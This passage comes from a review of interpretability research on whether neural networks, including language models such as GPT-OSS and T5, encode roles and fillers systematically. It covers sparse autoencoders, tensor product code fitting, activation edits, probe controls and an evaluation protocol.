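Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, so in principle they could avoid the probe's problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested them on artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 concepts. One target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the other half during the test.

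They compared several ways of finding which concepts were present. An autoencoder's encoder computes a code in a single step, using weights learned from the training combinations. FISTA, a slower algorithm, starts afresh with each activation and repeatedly adjusts the code until it finds a sparse combination of dictionary vectors that fits. This search doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in training, but it still needs a dictionary.

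With the true dictionary, the search identified the target concept's strength class correctly about 97% of the time in new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts, so the test was solvable. The autoencoders did much worse at recovering the concepts, and their codes gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder was the problem, since it had only learned to handle the training combinations. They kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the search, which hardly helped. Many of the dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions, so no search could recover the right concepts from them.

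They also tried an older method that learns a dictionary by alternating between finding the best codes and adjusting the vectors to fit them. It worked well with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it failed too. At 5,000, the cosine between its vectors and the true ones was only about 0.25. It still performed similarly on familiar and new combinations, so the problem was learning the concepts rather than recombining them.

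More data helped the older method but not the autoencoders. In a test with 100 concepts, 1,000 examples were enough for the older method to recover them almost perfectly, while the autoencoders continued to fall short.

In this experiment, the failures clearly came from the autoencoders. The researchers generated every activation by adding fixed concept vectors, and the search with the true dictionary found the concepts in combinations that the autoencoders could not handle. An autoencoder's failure on new combinations therefore does not prove that the underlying representation lacks compositional structure.

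It is harder to establish whether the same thing happens in language models, because nobody knows their true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. The older method averaged 95.8% accuracy, the linear probe 95.6% and the autoencoder 94.6%. This order matches the smaller artificial tests, but the differences are small and the tasks did not withhold any combinations. The researchers say no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text.

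The artificial data also has no roles. It tests whether a method can recognise A next to C after seeing A next to B, but not whether it can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

A successful search also doesn't show that the network itself can use what the search recovers. The network's later layers don't run FISTA, although they can do more than a linear probe. In the example with three concepts, they would need only one extra unit to recover the strength of A. This unit outputs zero when the activation's second number is positive and the size of that number when it is negative. Adding the output to the first number corrects for C. For the activation (0.2, −0.6), this gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the true strength of A.

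A network trained only on A with B and B with C would not need that unit, since the first number already gives the right answer. It could then make the same mistake as the probe on A with C, even though its activations encoded all three pairs in the same way. If a probe failed on a real network, an analyst who did not know the true dictionary could not tell whether the later layers failed too. The probe's failure would also look the same if the network had encoded A differently when C was present.

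## Do trained networks contain role and filler structure nobody designed?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on activations that are perfectly regular, so their failures are weak evidence about the network. An analyst can avoid part of this problem by guessing what code the network uses, building activations from that code, and checking whether the network still works when it receives them. McCoy and colleagues did this with tensor product codes, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that ordinary networks learn to combine roles and fillers systematically.

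### Fitting a code to a network

The method is DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". McCoy and colleagues explain it using small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder, which receives only that vector and writes the reversed list. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a held-out test set. The vector must therefore encode both the letters and their order, though nobody specified how it should do so.

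The analysis has four steps:

1. The analyst splits each list into fillers and roles. For Q M Z, the fillers are the letters and the roles might be first, second and third.
2. DISCOVER gives every filler and every role a vector, combines them in a tensor product code and applies one linear transformation.
3. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and the transformation until the output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector. The network itself doesn't change.
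4. The analyst gives the decoder DISCOVER's vector instead of the encoder's and counts how often it still writes the whole list correctly.

The formula for the encoder's vector E is

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

The matrix W and the constant vector b allow for the code being stretched, rotated or compressed. In this experiment, the filler and role vectors have 20 numbers each, so their product has 400, and W compresses these to 64.

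McCoy and colleagues tried five kinds of role. The best combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, as in "second from the left and third from the right". With these roles, the decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Positions from the right alone did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to write the last letter first. Positions from the left alone did poorly, as did a code that gave every letter the same role and therefore lost the order.

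These failures show that the formula can't fit just any network. If the roles are positions from the left, for example, then the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. A network's codes don't have to satisfy equations like this. Adding more roles doesn't guarantee a good fit either. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729 roles, compared with 21 for two-way positions, but it fitted worse in every case.

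The result holds across several types of network. McCoy and colleagues tested four architectures, including transformers, on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. With two-way positions, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3% for the other. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't require knowing the original order. A code without order fitted these networks reasonably well, though most still retained some information about order. The networks seem to learn roles mainly when the task requires them.

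### What a full stop encodes

A language model computes a separate activation for each word or word piece at every layer, so no single vector obviously represents a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the activation at the final full stop, the first point where the model has processed the entire sentence. They studied seven language models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, at five layers each.

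These models have no decoder that works from the full stop alone, so the researchers trained a network to write out each sentence from the activation at its full stop. It made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", in which any of 80 occupations could be the subject or the object. It also recovered most lists of three to five nouns. When the sentences were more varied, with passives and subordinate clauses, it typically reproduced more than half of them word for word.

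The researchers then gave the reader DISCOVER's vectors. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the reader again made no mistakes on the simple sentences. It did about as well on the lists as it had with the real activations. For the varied sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject". This was still true when the researchers trained new readers to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words.

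At the full stop, the models seem to store something closer to a transcript of the sentence than an analysis of who did what. A transcript is enough to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but a later process would have to work out that John is also the lover in "Mary is loved by John".

The reader did better with DISCOVER's approximations than with the model's own activations, even though it had trained only on the model's activations. At the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it reproduced 96% of the varied sentences from the approximations and 71% from the originals. McCoy and colleagues think that the real activations follow the code imperfectly and that DISCOVER removes the noise. They take this as support for Smolensky's view that symbolic descriptions of networks are approximately true.

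The same result reveals a weakness in the test. DISCOVER builds its vector from the sentence, so it can restore details that the model's activation had blurred or lost. A high score therefore shows that the reader can use a perfectly regular code, but not that the model produces one for every sentence. The reader failed on 29% of the real activations. If most of those failures involved particular words in particular positions, the model would be unsystematic, and substituting cleaner vectors would hide this.

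### Replacing activations inside GPT-OSS

The reader was a new network, so its success also doesn't show that the language models themselves use the code. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights are public, had to work from DISCOVER's vectors itself.

The researchers gave the model six tasks. It had to solve arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, and predict the output of short Python programs. It also had to put sentences into the passive, change them from past to present tense, and turn them into questions. For each task, they replaced the activations for every part of the input that varied, at all 25 layers, and let the model write its answer. With the best roles, the model's accuracy was close to normal on every task. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in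 arithmetic.

The best roles were specific to the task, such as "subject noun" and "adjective describing the object" for sentences, or "second letter in the list x" for programs. Codes did better when each activation contained the preceding words as well as its own. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activation at "helped" contains "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as stored at the verb".

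Roles based on grammar fitted GPT-OSS better than roles based on word order, though only slightly in the sentence tasks. They did not fit better at the full stops, so the model may use word order in some places and grammar in others.

However, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. GPT-OSS normally answered 76% of the logic problems correctly. The experiment measured how many answers were correct after the replacement, not whether the model made the same mistakes. If its usual mistakes came from irregularities in its activations, the replacement could have removed some of those mistakes.

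### Moving a word to another role

Editing an activation avoids some of this difficulty, because most of the activation stays as the model computed it. A tensor product code is a sum, so an analyst can subtract one part and add another. To change the list Q M Z to Q M U, McCoy and colleagues subtracted DISCOVER's code for "Z in third place" from the network's own vector and added its code for "U in third place". The edit changes every number in the vector slightly. In the letter networks, nearly all such edits had the expected effect on the output.

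Researchers tested 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits replaced one filler with another, such as changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits like this one worked 97.8% of the time.

Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added it as one describing the subject. The model then had to carry out its task as if it had read the second sentence. These edits are closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples because they rearrange the parts without replacing them.

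| Task | What the edit moved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Two numbers, which swapped places | 97.8% |
| Python | A letter, from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Changing tense | An adjective, from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Changing tense | A prepositional phrase, from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Changing tense | A relative clause, from object to subject | 95.8% |

In one example, moving a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one meant that a verb in the output also had to become plural. The model made this change, which suggests that its later processing used the new role.

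GPT-OSS uses position only to adjust how strongly words attend to one another. Unlike some earlier transformers, it doesn't add a vector for each word's position to its activations. The role information that these edits changed must therefore have emerged in training.

McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the activation at the word itself. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role became much less reliable. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at the word, while its role is spread across the sentence, so an analyst who examined one activation at a time could easily miss the role.

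The edits could still have worked by changing the order of the words instead of their grammatical roles. To check this, the researchers compared two edits:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

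Both pairs move "popular" from fifth place to eighth. In the first, it moves from a phrase describing the subject into the object. In the second, it moves from the object into a phrase describing the object. If the model stored only word order, the vectors that produce one change should also produce the other. In the tense task, the right vectors worked every time and the swapped ones never did.

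The separation was less clear for relative clauses. When the researchers moved an adjective in the opposite direction in these sentences, the correct vectors succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the exchanged vectors also succeeded 39% of the time for one sentence type and 61% for the other. The roles in GPT-OSS reflect grammatical structure in these sentences too, but they aren't fully independent of word order.

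About one edit in ten failed overall, and the average doesn't reveal whether certain words or roles accounted for most of the failures.

### Predicting pairs the fit never included

None of these results rules out the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, in which "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have unrelated vectors. DISCOVER can fit such a scheme if its vectors are long enough, even though it multiplies fillers by roles.

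Suppose each filler vector has a single 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and so does each role vector. The tensor product of "cats" and "subject" is then a matrix with a single 1, in a cell that no other pair uses. The transformation W can turn each cell into any vector, so the formula works as a list with a separate entry for every pair, even though it still has the form of a tensor product code.

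McCoy and colleagues therefore removed some pairs from the data they used to fit DISCOVER. In one test with letters, A never appeared in first place, B never appeared in second place, and so on. DISCOVER still learned a vector for A from other positions, and a vector for "first place" from other letters. The researchers then used it to encode lists that contained the missing pairs. This can work if the network combines shared vectors, but not if it gives each pair an unrelated vector, because then the fitted data contain no information about the vectors for the missing pairs.

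They compared the results with a strong baseline, a system that guesses the missing pairs by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W and the letter-position pairs for A, C and D are missing. A system that has learned the positions of M, Q and W can guess how the three remaining letters match the three remaining positions. There are 3! = 6 ways to match them, so it would be right one time in six. With n missing pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 100% for one missing pair, 50% for two, about 4% for four and less than 1% for five. Examples with several missing pairs are therefore the most informative.

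To check that the test works, the researchers built two networks with known codes. One used a tensor product code and the other used an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both well when no pairs were missing. When pairs were missing, it succeeded on the tensor product network and failed completely on the random one.

Most of the trained networks behaved like the tensor product network. When several pairs were missing, DISCOVER performed well above the baseline for eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and letter task. The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave lists. Results for some of the other combinations varied considerably from run to run. DISCOVER also beat the baseline on full stops in all seven language models, except in the first layer of some, and on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks.

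These results depend partly on a penalty used in fitting DISCOVER. It favours filler and role vectors that use fewer dimensions, which leaves less room for a separate entry for every pair. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using some of the missing pairs and ran the final test on others. For the full stops, the penalty raised DISCOVER's accuracy on examples with five missing pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90% in three models during tuning. For the three sentence tasks in GPT-OSS, accuracy with two missing pairs was already 100% without the penalty.

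The penalty doesn't undermine the conclusion. It makes DISCOVER search for shared vectors, but it can't make the network's activations consist of them, and a wrong prediction for a missing pair would still produce the wrong output. The result does show that two descriptions can fit the same activations equally well until someone tests both on new pairs.

Arithmetic was the exception among GPT-OSS's tasks. During tuning, accuracy on arithmetic with two missing pairs was 43% even with the penalty, below the 50% baseline. The model may encode numbers less uniformly than words. Alternatively, DISCOVER may have had too few examples, because there are only ten digits and the test removed nine of them from one position each. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

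The test is also limited because it withheld pairs only from DISCOVER. The networks themselves were trained normally, so the letter networks, for example, had trained on many lists that began with A. The test therefore shows that a network uniformly encodes the combinations it was trained on, but it doesn't show how the network would encode a combination missing from its training.

### Other methods as views of one code

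If networks use tensor product codes, those codes should also explain why other methods of analysis work. Zhang and McCoy tested this by fitting tensor product codes to networks that copy or reverse digits and to models that process simple sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician". They then built several standard analysis tools from the fitted codes, without training the tools separately.

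The simplest is the additive analogy. Researchers have long known that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" can come close to the vector for "queen". Zhang and McCoy found the same pattern in sequences. Subtracting the activation for 3 1 0 from the activation for 2 1 7 and adding the one for 3 5 0 gives approximately the activation for 2 5 7. In a tensor product code, this follows from cancellation. The sequences 3 5 0 and 3 1 0 differ only in second place, so subtracting one from the other leaves

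W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

where f₅ and f₁ are the vectors for the digits 5 and 1, and r₂ is the vector for second place. Adding this to the activation for 2 1 7 replaces the 1 with a 5. Analogies that Zhang and McCoy computed from the fitted code were at least as accurate as analogies between real activations.

A linear probe is similar to unbinding. A probe for the subject of a sentence was built by approximately reversing W, applying the unbinding vector for the subject role and comparing the result with the vector for each word. On the sentence model EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified every subject, while a trained probe identified 99.8%. On ModernBERT, another sentence model, the probe built from unbinding identified only 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for the trained probe.

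The constructed probes also tended to do poorly where trained probes did. In one network that reversed digit sequences, the trained probe identified the first digit 58.7% of the time and the constructed probe 57.3%. Yet the network's decoder reversed every sequence correctly, so the network had encoded the first digit.

Zhang and McCoy also built a sparse autoencoder with one entry for each combination of word and role, such as "actor as subject". It reconstructed the activations nearly as well as trained autoencoders, explaining 96% of the variation on average. In ModernBERT, its entries also matched the intended concepts much better than a trained autoencoder's did, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the constructed autoencoder was given the right list of concepts. Its separate entries for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" resemble the echo features that Wattenberg and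 Viégas predicted, since their labels don't show that both entries contain the same vector for "actor".

The last tool was activation patching, in which an analyst copies an activation from one input into the processing of another. In one example, a model had to complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the ___". Copying the right activation from a sentence about a linguist made the model more likely to answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy obtained almost the same effects in three language models by calculating the difference between "actor" and "linguist" from the fitted code. The effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998 or higher across layers and word positions.

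One equation accounts for an impressive range of results, but they are weaker evidence for shared roles than they appear. Cancellation, patching and a dictionary of word-role pairs would work just as well if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had unrelated vectors. The probes could also work in that case, because the fitted vectors were long enough to give each pair a separate entry.

Zhang and McCoy's own test with missing pairs is therefore more important. They withheld seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position. In three models designed to summarise sentences, the fitted code explained 97% of the variation in ordinary test sentences and 95% in sentences with at least one missing pair. In the digit networks, the decoder wrote 94% of sequences with missing pairs entirely correctly when its input came from the fitted code, though the figure was 82% for one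 network.

In experiments without missing pairs, the fitted code also accounted for only 64% to 74% of the variation in three language models' activations, compared with at least 90% in the sentence models. The activations at the full stops may contain other information unrelated to the sentence's structure, or they may follow the code only loosely.

### Separate subnetworks for separate rules

These experiments describe what activations contain, not how a network computes them. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) had already looked for parts in the computation itself. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule.

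A network could solve this task by checking separately for "inside" and "touching", or by comparing each image with a stored template of both together. Lepori and colleagues searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching", then deleted those weights from the full network. If the network checks for the two properties separately, it should get worse at detecting "inside" but still detect "touching".

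This pattern appeared often, both in image networks and in BERT-Small, a small language model that had to judge whether subjects and verbs agreed. In BERT-Small, the pattern was more consistent when the model had first trained on a large body of text. But the separation was rarely perfect. In networks that had learned a rule about number and touching, touching had its own small set of weights, while number was more spread out. Some results were also no different from those for networks with random weights, so they are not evidence of learned structure.

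This supports the idea that training can produce separate parts without anyone designing them. It is weaker evidence about systematicity, because the networks only had to check whether both properties were present. "Inside" and "touching" have no roles to exchange, so the experiment has no equivalent of turning "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John".

### What the analyst supplies

In the main DISCOVER experiments, McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves because they wanted to find out how networks encode structure in cases where the structure is fairly clear. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers let the method learn its own roles for a simple artificial language. Nobody has yet shown that learning roles this way works for the range of text a modern language model can handle.

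A successful fit doesn't show that the network uses the roles the analyst chose. If a network records only positions from the left, two-way positions will also fit it perfectly, because they include the position from the left. To find out which distinctions the network makes, an analyst would have to merge or remove roles until the fit got worse. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this because they only needed to show that some tensor product code fits. Their formula also covers most of the compressed codes designers have proposed, including Plate's, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network resembles.

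Some of the roles for GPT-OSS are very specific. The code for passive sentences has 1,130 roles, and the code for Python programs has 3,771. In arithmetic, a digit's role depends on whether it is negative and which operators come before it. A good fit means little if the roles are too specific, but these roles don't depend on the particular words or digits around a filler, so they are far from a separate code for every input. The test with missing pairs is a further safeguard, and arithmetic is the task that failed it.

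That test used narrow templates. One produced only sentences like "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the judge". McCoy and colleagues avoided more varied sentences because a noun they withheld as subject might still appear in second place with another grammatical role, and DISCOVER could learn from that. But in a fixed template, the first subject is always the second word, so success shows that different nouns combine with that role in the same way, not that a noun has the same role when it is the subject of a short sentence, a long sentence and a question.

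The tasks were also completely regular. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple symbolic program could perform any of them perfectly. Most ordinary language isn't this regular. For example, a reader has to decide from context whether "kicked the bucket" is an idiom, and it remains unclear whether the same roles and fillers would describe a model's activations when it makes that decision.

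## What evidence would show that a found structure is systematic?

McCoy and colleagues' experiments are good evidence of shared vectors for words and roles, but only within narrow templates. Someone who claims that "Mary" and "subject" are constituents of a network's representations should be able to show five things:

1. A probe can read the structure from the activations better than suitable controls can. Otherwise the probe may have learned the task itself, or it may be relying on something simpler, such as a word's position.
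2. The structure is the same across contexts. Otherwise the analyst may have put one label on several unrelated codes for Mary.
3. The description extends to pairs of words and roles that the analyst did not use to find it. Otherwise it may be a list with a separate entry for each pair.
4. The network uses the structure to produce its output. Otherwise the information may be present but have no effect.
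5. The result holds beyond the template the analyst studied. Otherwise "subject" may only mean "second word".

Studies often meet some of these conditions without testing the others. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, whose work Vegner and colleagues describe, found vectors that language models use to bind entities together. The subjects and objects in their sentences couldn't be swapped, so the experiment did not test systematicity.

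In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used images that combined three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline into 18 classes. They trained probes to detect a concept such as "horizontal" on some classes and tested them on others. The probes also worked on the other classes, which suggests that the networks encoded the concept in a similar way across classes. Lovering and Pavlick then removed a concept from the activations to test whether it affected the networks' predictions as expected. Accuracy should have fallen to chance on classes that depend on the concept and stayed the same on the others, but the results did not fit this pattern.

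The failure may have come from the tool, because Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't test whether a network needs a concept. Other directions may still carry the same information.

### Probes that learn the task

A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined this problem in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them.

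| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest can also memorise nearly all the random ones, so its accuracy on the real tags is the weakest evidence about ELMo.

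However, selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe, because some representations make words easier to memorise than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights.

A control also has to match the shortcut the analyst is worried about. Giving words random tags can't reveal whether a probe relies on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for this by giving all activations at the same position in a model's written reasoning the same random label. For a claim about subjects, an analyst could compare words that occupy the same position in active and passive sentences but have different roles.

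### Analyses that succeed on untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it didn't correct for making thousands of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for analysing neural networks have a similar problem, and proposes also running each analysis on a network with random weights. If the analysis gives the same result on that network, training can't explain the result.

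Interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe a sample of the dictionary entries, then scored how well each description predicted where its entry was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers as input.

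Even a random network gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a dictionary entry for that word. Heap and colleagues counted how many distinct words activated each entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. The good scores for random networks therefore don't show that dictionaries from trained models are meaningless.

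Other measures better separate trained networks from those with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports an average detection score of 0.801 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for the same architecture with random weights. But in a random version of Mistral 7B, 11 of 175 concepts still passed the detection threshold.

The problem remains when researchers intervene on a network. Many intervention studies rely on causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a system implements an algorithm. The analyst specifies how the network's states translate into the algorithm's variables. Editing the network, running it and translating the result must then give the same answer as making the corresponding edit in the algorithm and running that.

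Whether a match between a network and an algorithm is evidence of systematic structure depends on which translations between them are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation's complexity, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. They also trained translations on Pythia models, which had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A complex translation perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task to networks with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

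Sutter and colleagues scored the translations on held-out examples, and this ordinary split between training and test data did not expose the problem. An analyst has to restrict the translation in advance, as McCoy and colleagues did by requiring each word to have the same vector in every role. Geiger and colleagues likewise think the best way to choose a translation is to ask what it predicts in new cases.

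### Interventions that work by an unintended route

An edit can change a network's output as predicted without touching anything the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for one sentence and −1 for another, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is 0 for both sentences, so the network doesn't use this activation to tell them apart.

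Now suppose the analyst runs the network on the second sentence, whose activation is (−1, 0), and replaces only the part of that activation along the direction (1, 1) with the same part from the first sentence. That part is (0.5, 0.5) for the first sentence and (−0.5, −0.5) for the second, so the edit adds (1, 1).

| What the analyst copies | Edited activation | Change in the number that later layers read |
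|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The part along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Editing along (1, 1) changes the output by giving the second number a value it doesn't have for either sentence. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will find (1, 1), and the analyst may conclude that this direction encodes the difference between the sentences.

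*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) discusses a case that Makelov and colleagues measured in a language model. Copying one learned direction in a layer shifted the model's preference between two names by 46.7% in the intended direction, but copying the layer's whole activation shifted it by 8% the other way. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues dispute that interpretation.

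Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the comparison is useful whichever side is right. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, as +1 and −1 add up to 0 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In a model that judged film reviews, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. The researchers had trained that direction with an objective that rewards larger effects. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole review, most of the excess disappeared.

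McCoy and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because they fitted their vectors to the network's activations rather than to the effects of the edits. Interventions can also miss a structure that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases where removing a component changed nothing because another component took over its function.

### A protocol with four verdicts

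Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, combine many of these checks in a procedure called BOUNDED-RS. The analyst declares an explanation of some systematic behaviour and fixes the rules for judging it before interpreting the results. The explanation then receives one of four verdicts:

- "Unsupported" means that the tests found no reliable evidence for the proposed representation or its use.
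- "Present-only" means that a probe can recover the representation, but there is too little evidence that the network uses it.
- "Causal-use" means that a probe can recover the representation and that edits to it change the output more than control edits do.
- "Undetermined" means that the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, or that two verdicts fit it about equally well.

Cao and Wang applied this to T5-small, a Google language model, after training it to turn sentences into logical forms such as help(agent=freya, theme=kira), where the theme is the person being helped. They built 96 matched sets of seven sentences. Each set has a simple active sentence and a paraphrase that may be passive or contain a relative clause. The other five sentences replace the agent, the theme or both, swap the two, or swap the words that modify them.

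The model trained on 64 sets and was then correct on every sentence in the other 32. These included passive sentences with a relative clause, a combination that never occurred in training.

Cao and Wang tested whether the model uses a representation by editing its activations in three ways. They copied the relevant part from one sentence to another, removed or weakened it, and copied it from an easy sentence into a harder one with the same meaning. They compared each effect with that of the strongest control, such as copying the wrong role. In one set, copying the right signal had an effect of 0.512, compared with 0.181 for the strongest control.

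They needed a boundary to decide whether such an advantage is large enough, and they set it using models whose correct verdict they knew. Normally trained models served as examples of causal use. For present-only, they took the same models and weakened the connection through which the part that writes the output reads the encoded sentence. The encoding was still there, but the model could make little use of it. Models trained on scrambled answers or very little data served as unsupported cases. The boundary for the advantage came out at 0.245. A formula then converts each measurement x into a score between 0 and 1:

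score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.245)/0.05))

An advantage exactly at the boundary scores 0.5, and an advantage of 0.331 scores about 0.85. Correct behaviour counts for at most 4% of the decision. A verdict of causal use also requires that most edited activations resemble natural ones and that the effects appear on most of the sentences where the explanation predicts them.

### Binding and geometry in T5

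Cao and Wang compared two explanations that could both be true of the same model. The binding explanation, that the model tracks which name fills which role, received the causal-use verdict. Copying the role signal gave an average advantage of 0.337, with the whole 95% interval (0.301 to 0.371) above the boundary. The verdict was the same for five training runs and for all 487 parameter settings that still classified the calibration models correctly.

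The geometric explanation attributes the behaviour to relations spread across the activations, such as links between successive steps in generating the output. "Geometry" could mean almost anything, so Cao and Wang listed 36 candidate objects of three types and limited any negative conclusion to that list. No candidate passed, and the explanation was judged "unsupported".

This negative result is narrower than it first appears, because only 12 of the 36 candidates, the links between steps, were eligible for the decisive test. The other two types failed an earlier screening stage. The result for the links is fairly convincing, because the same search found a link that Cao and Wang had built into other models. They did no equivalent check for the other two types, and they did not include curved surfaces or sparse-autoencoder features among the candidates. Some broader geometric edits did change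 the output, but the experiment couldn't show which object was responsible.

Even the positive verdict doesn't establish full systematicity. The predicted effects appeared on about 65% of the relevant sentences, but the rules require only more than 50%, so a model that handled most names uniformly and failed on a few could pass. The experiment also withheld a combination of grammatical constructions, not particular pairs of names and roles, so it doesn't show what the model would do with a name it had seen only as a theme.

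### How often is the full protocol wrong?

Cao and Wang also tested their rules on 41 cases they had built themselves, so they knew the correct answers. The model used the representation in seven of them.

| Rule for concluding that the model uses a representation | False conclusions in 34 noncausal cases | Causal cases found |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can recover it | 13 | 7 of 7 |
| Editing it changes the output, without further checks | 7 | 7 of 7 |
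| Full protocol | 1 | 7 of 7 |

Assuming that a network uses any information that can be recovered from it was wrong in 38% of the 34 noncausal cases, and relying on unchecked edits was wrong in 21%. The full protocol was wrong in one case (3%), partly because it left six cases undecided. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 15%.

The protocol is least reliable when a model contains information but does not use it. On separate test models for the binding explanation, it was correct in five of six cases. In the other case, it wrongly concluded that the model causally used information that was only present. For geometry, it correctly identified only one of the three models that contained the information without using it.

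Both main verdicts also held for the larger T5-base. On part of SLOG, an existing benchmark of artificial sentences, binding received the causal-use verdict in two of three training runs and "undetermined" in the third. Cao and Wang have not tested other architectures or large language models, and all their sentences are synthetic.

The protocol can test only explanations specified in advance, so it can't discover a mechanism nobody has thought of. Each new explanation needs its own detector, edits and controls. The edits require pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one respect. Templates can produce hundreds of these pairs, but ordinary text rarely contains them.

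## Does success on new combinations show systematic representations?

Most researchers use a simpler test than Cao and Wang's protocol. They withhold some combinations from training and check whether the network gets them right. This test measures behavioural systematicity. How much it shows about the network's representations depends partly on how new the combinations really are.

### Three levels of novelty

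Suppose a network correctly interprets "Mary loves John", which was not in its training data. If other training sentences had Mary as subject and John as object, the network only had to put familiar words in familiar places. The task was harder if Mary had appeared only as an object. Hadley (1992) used this difference to define three levels of systematicity in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, and set them out again in 1994.

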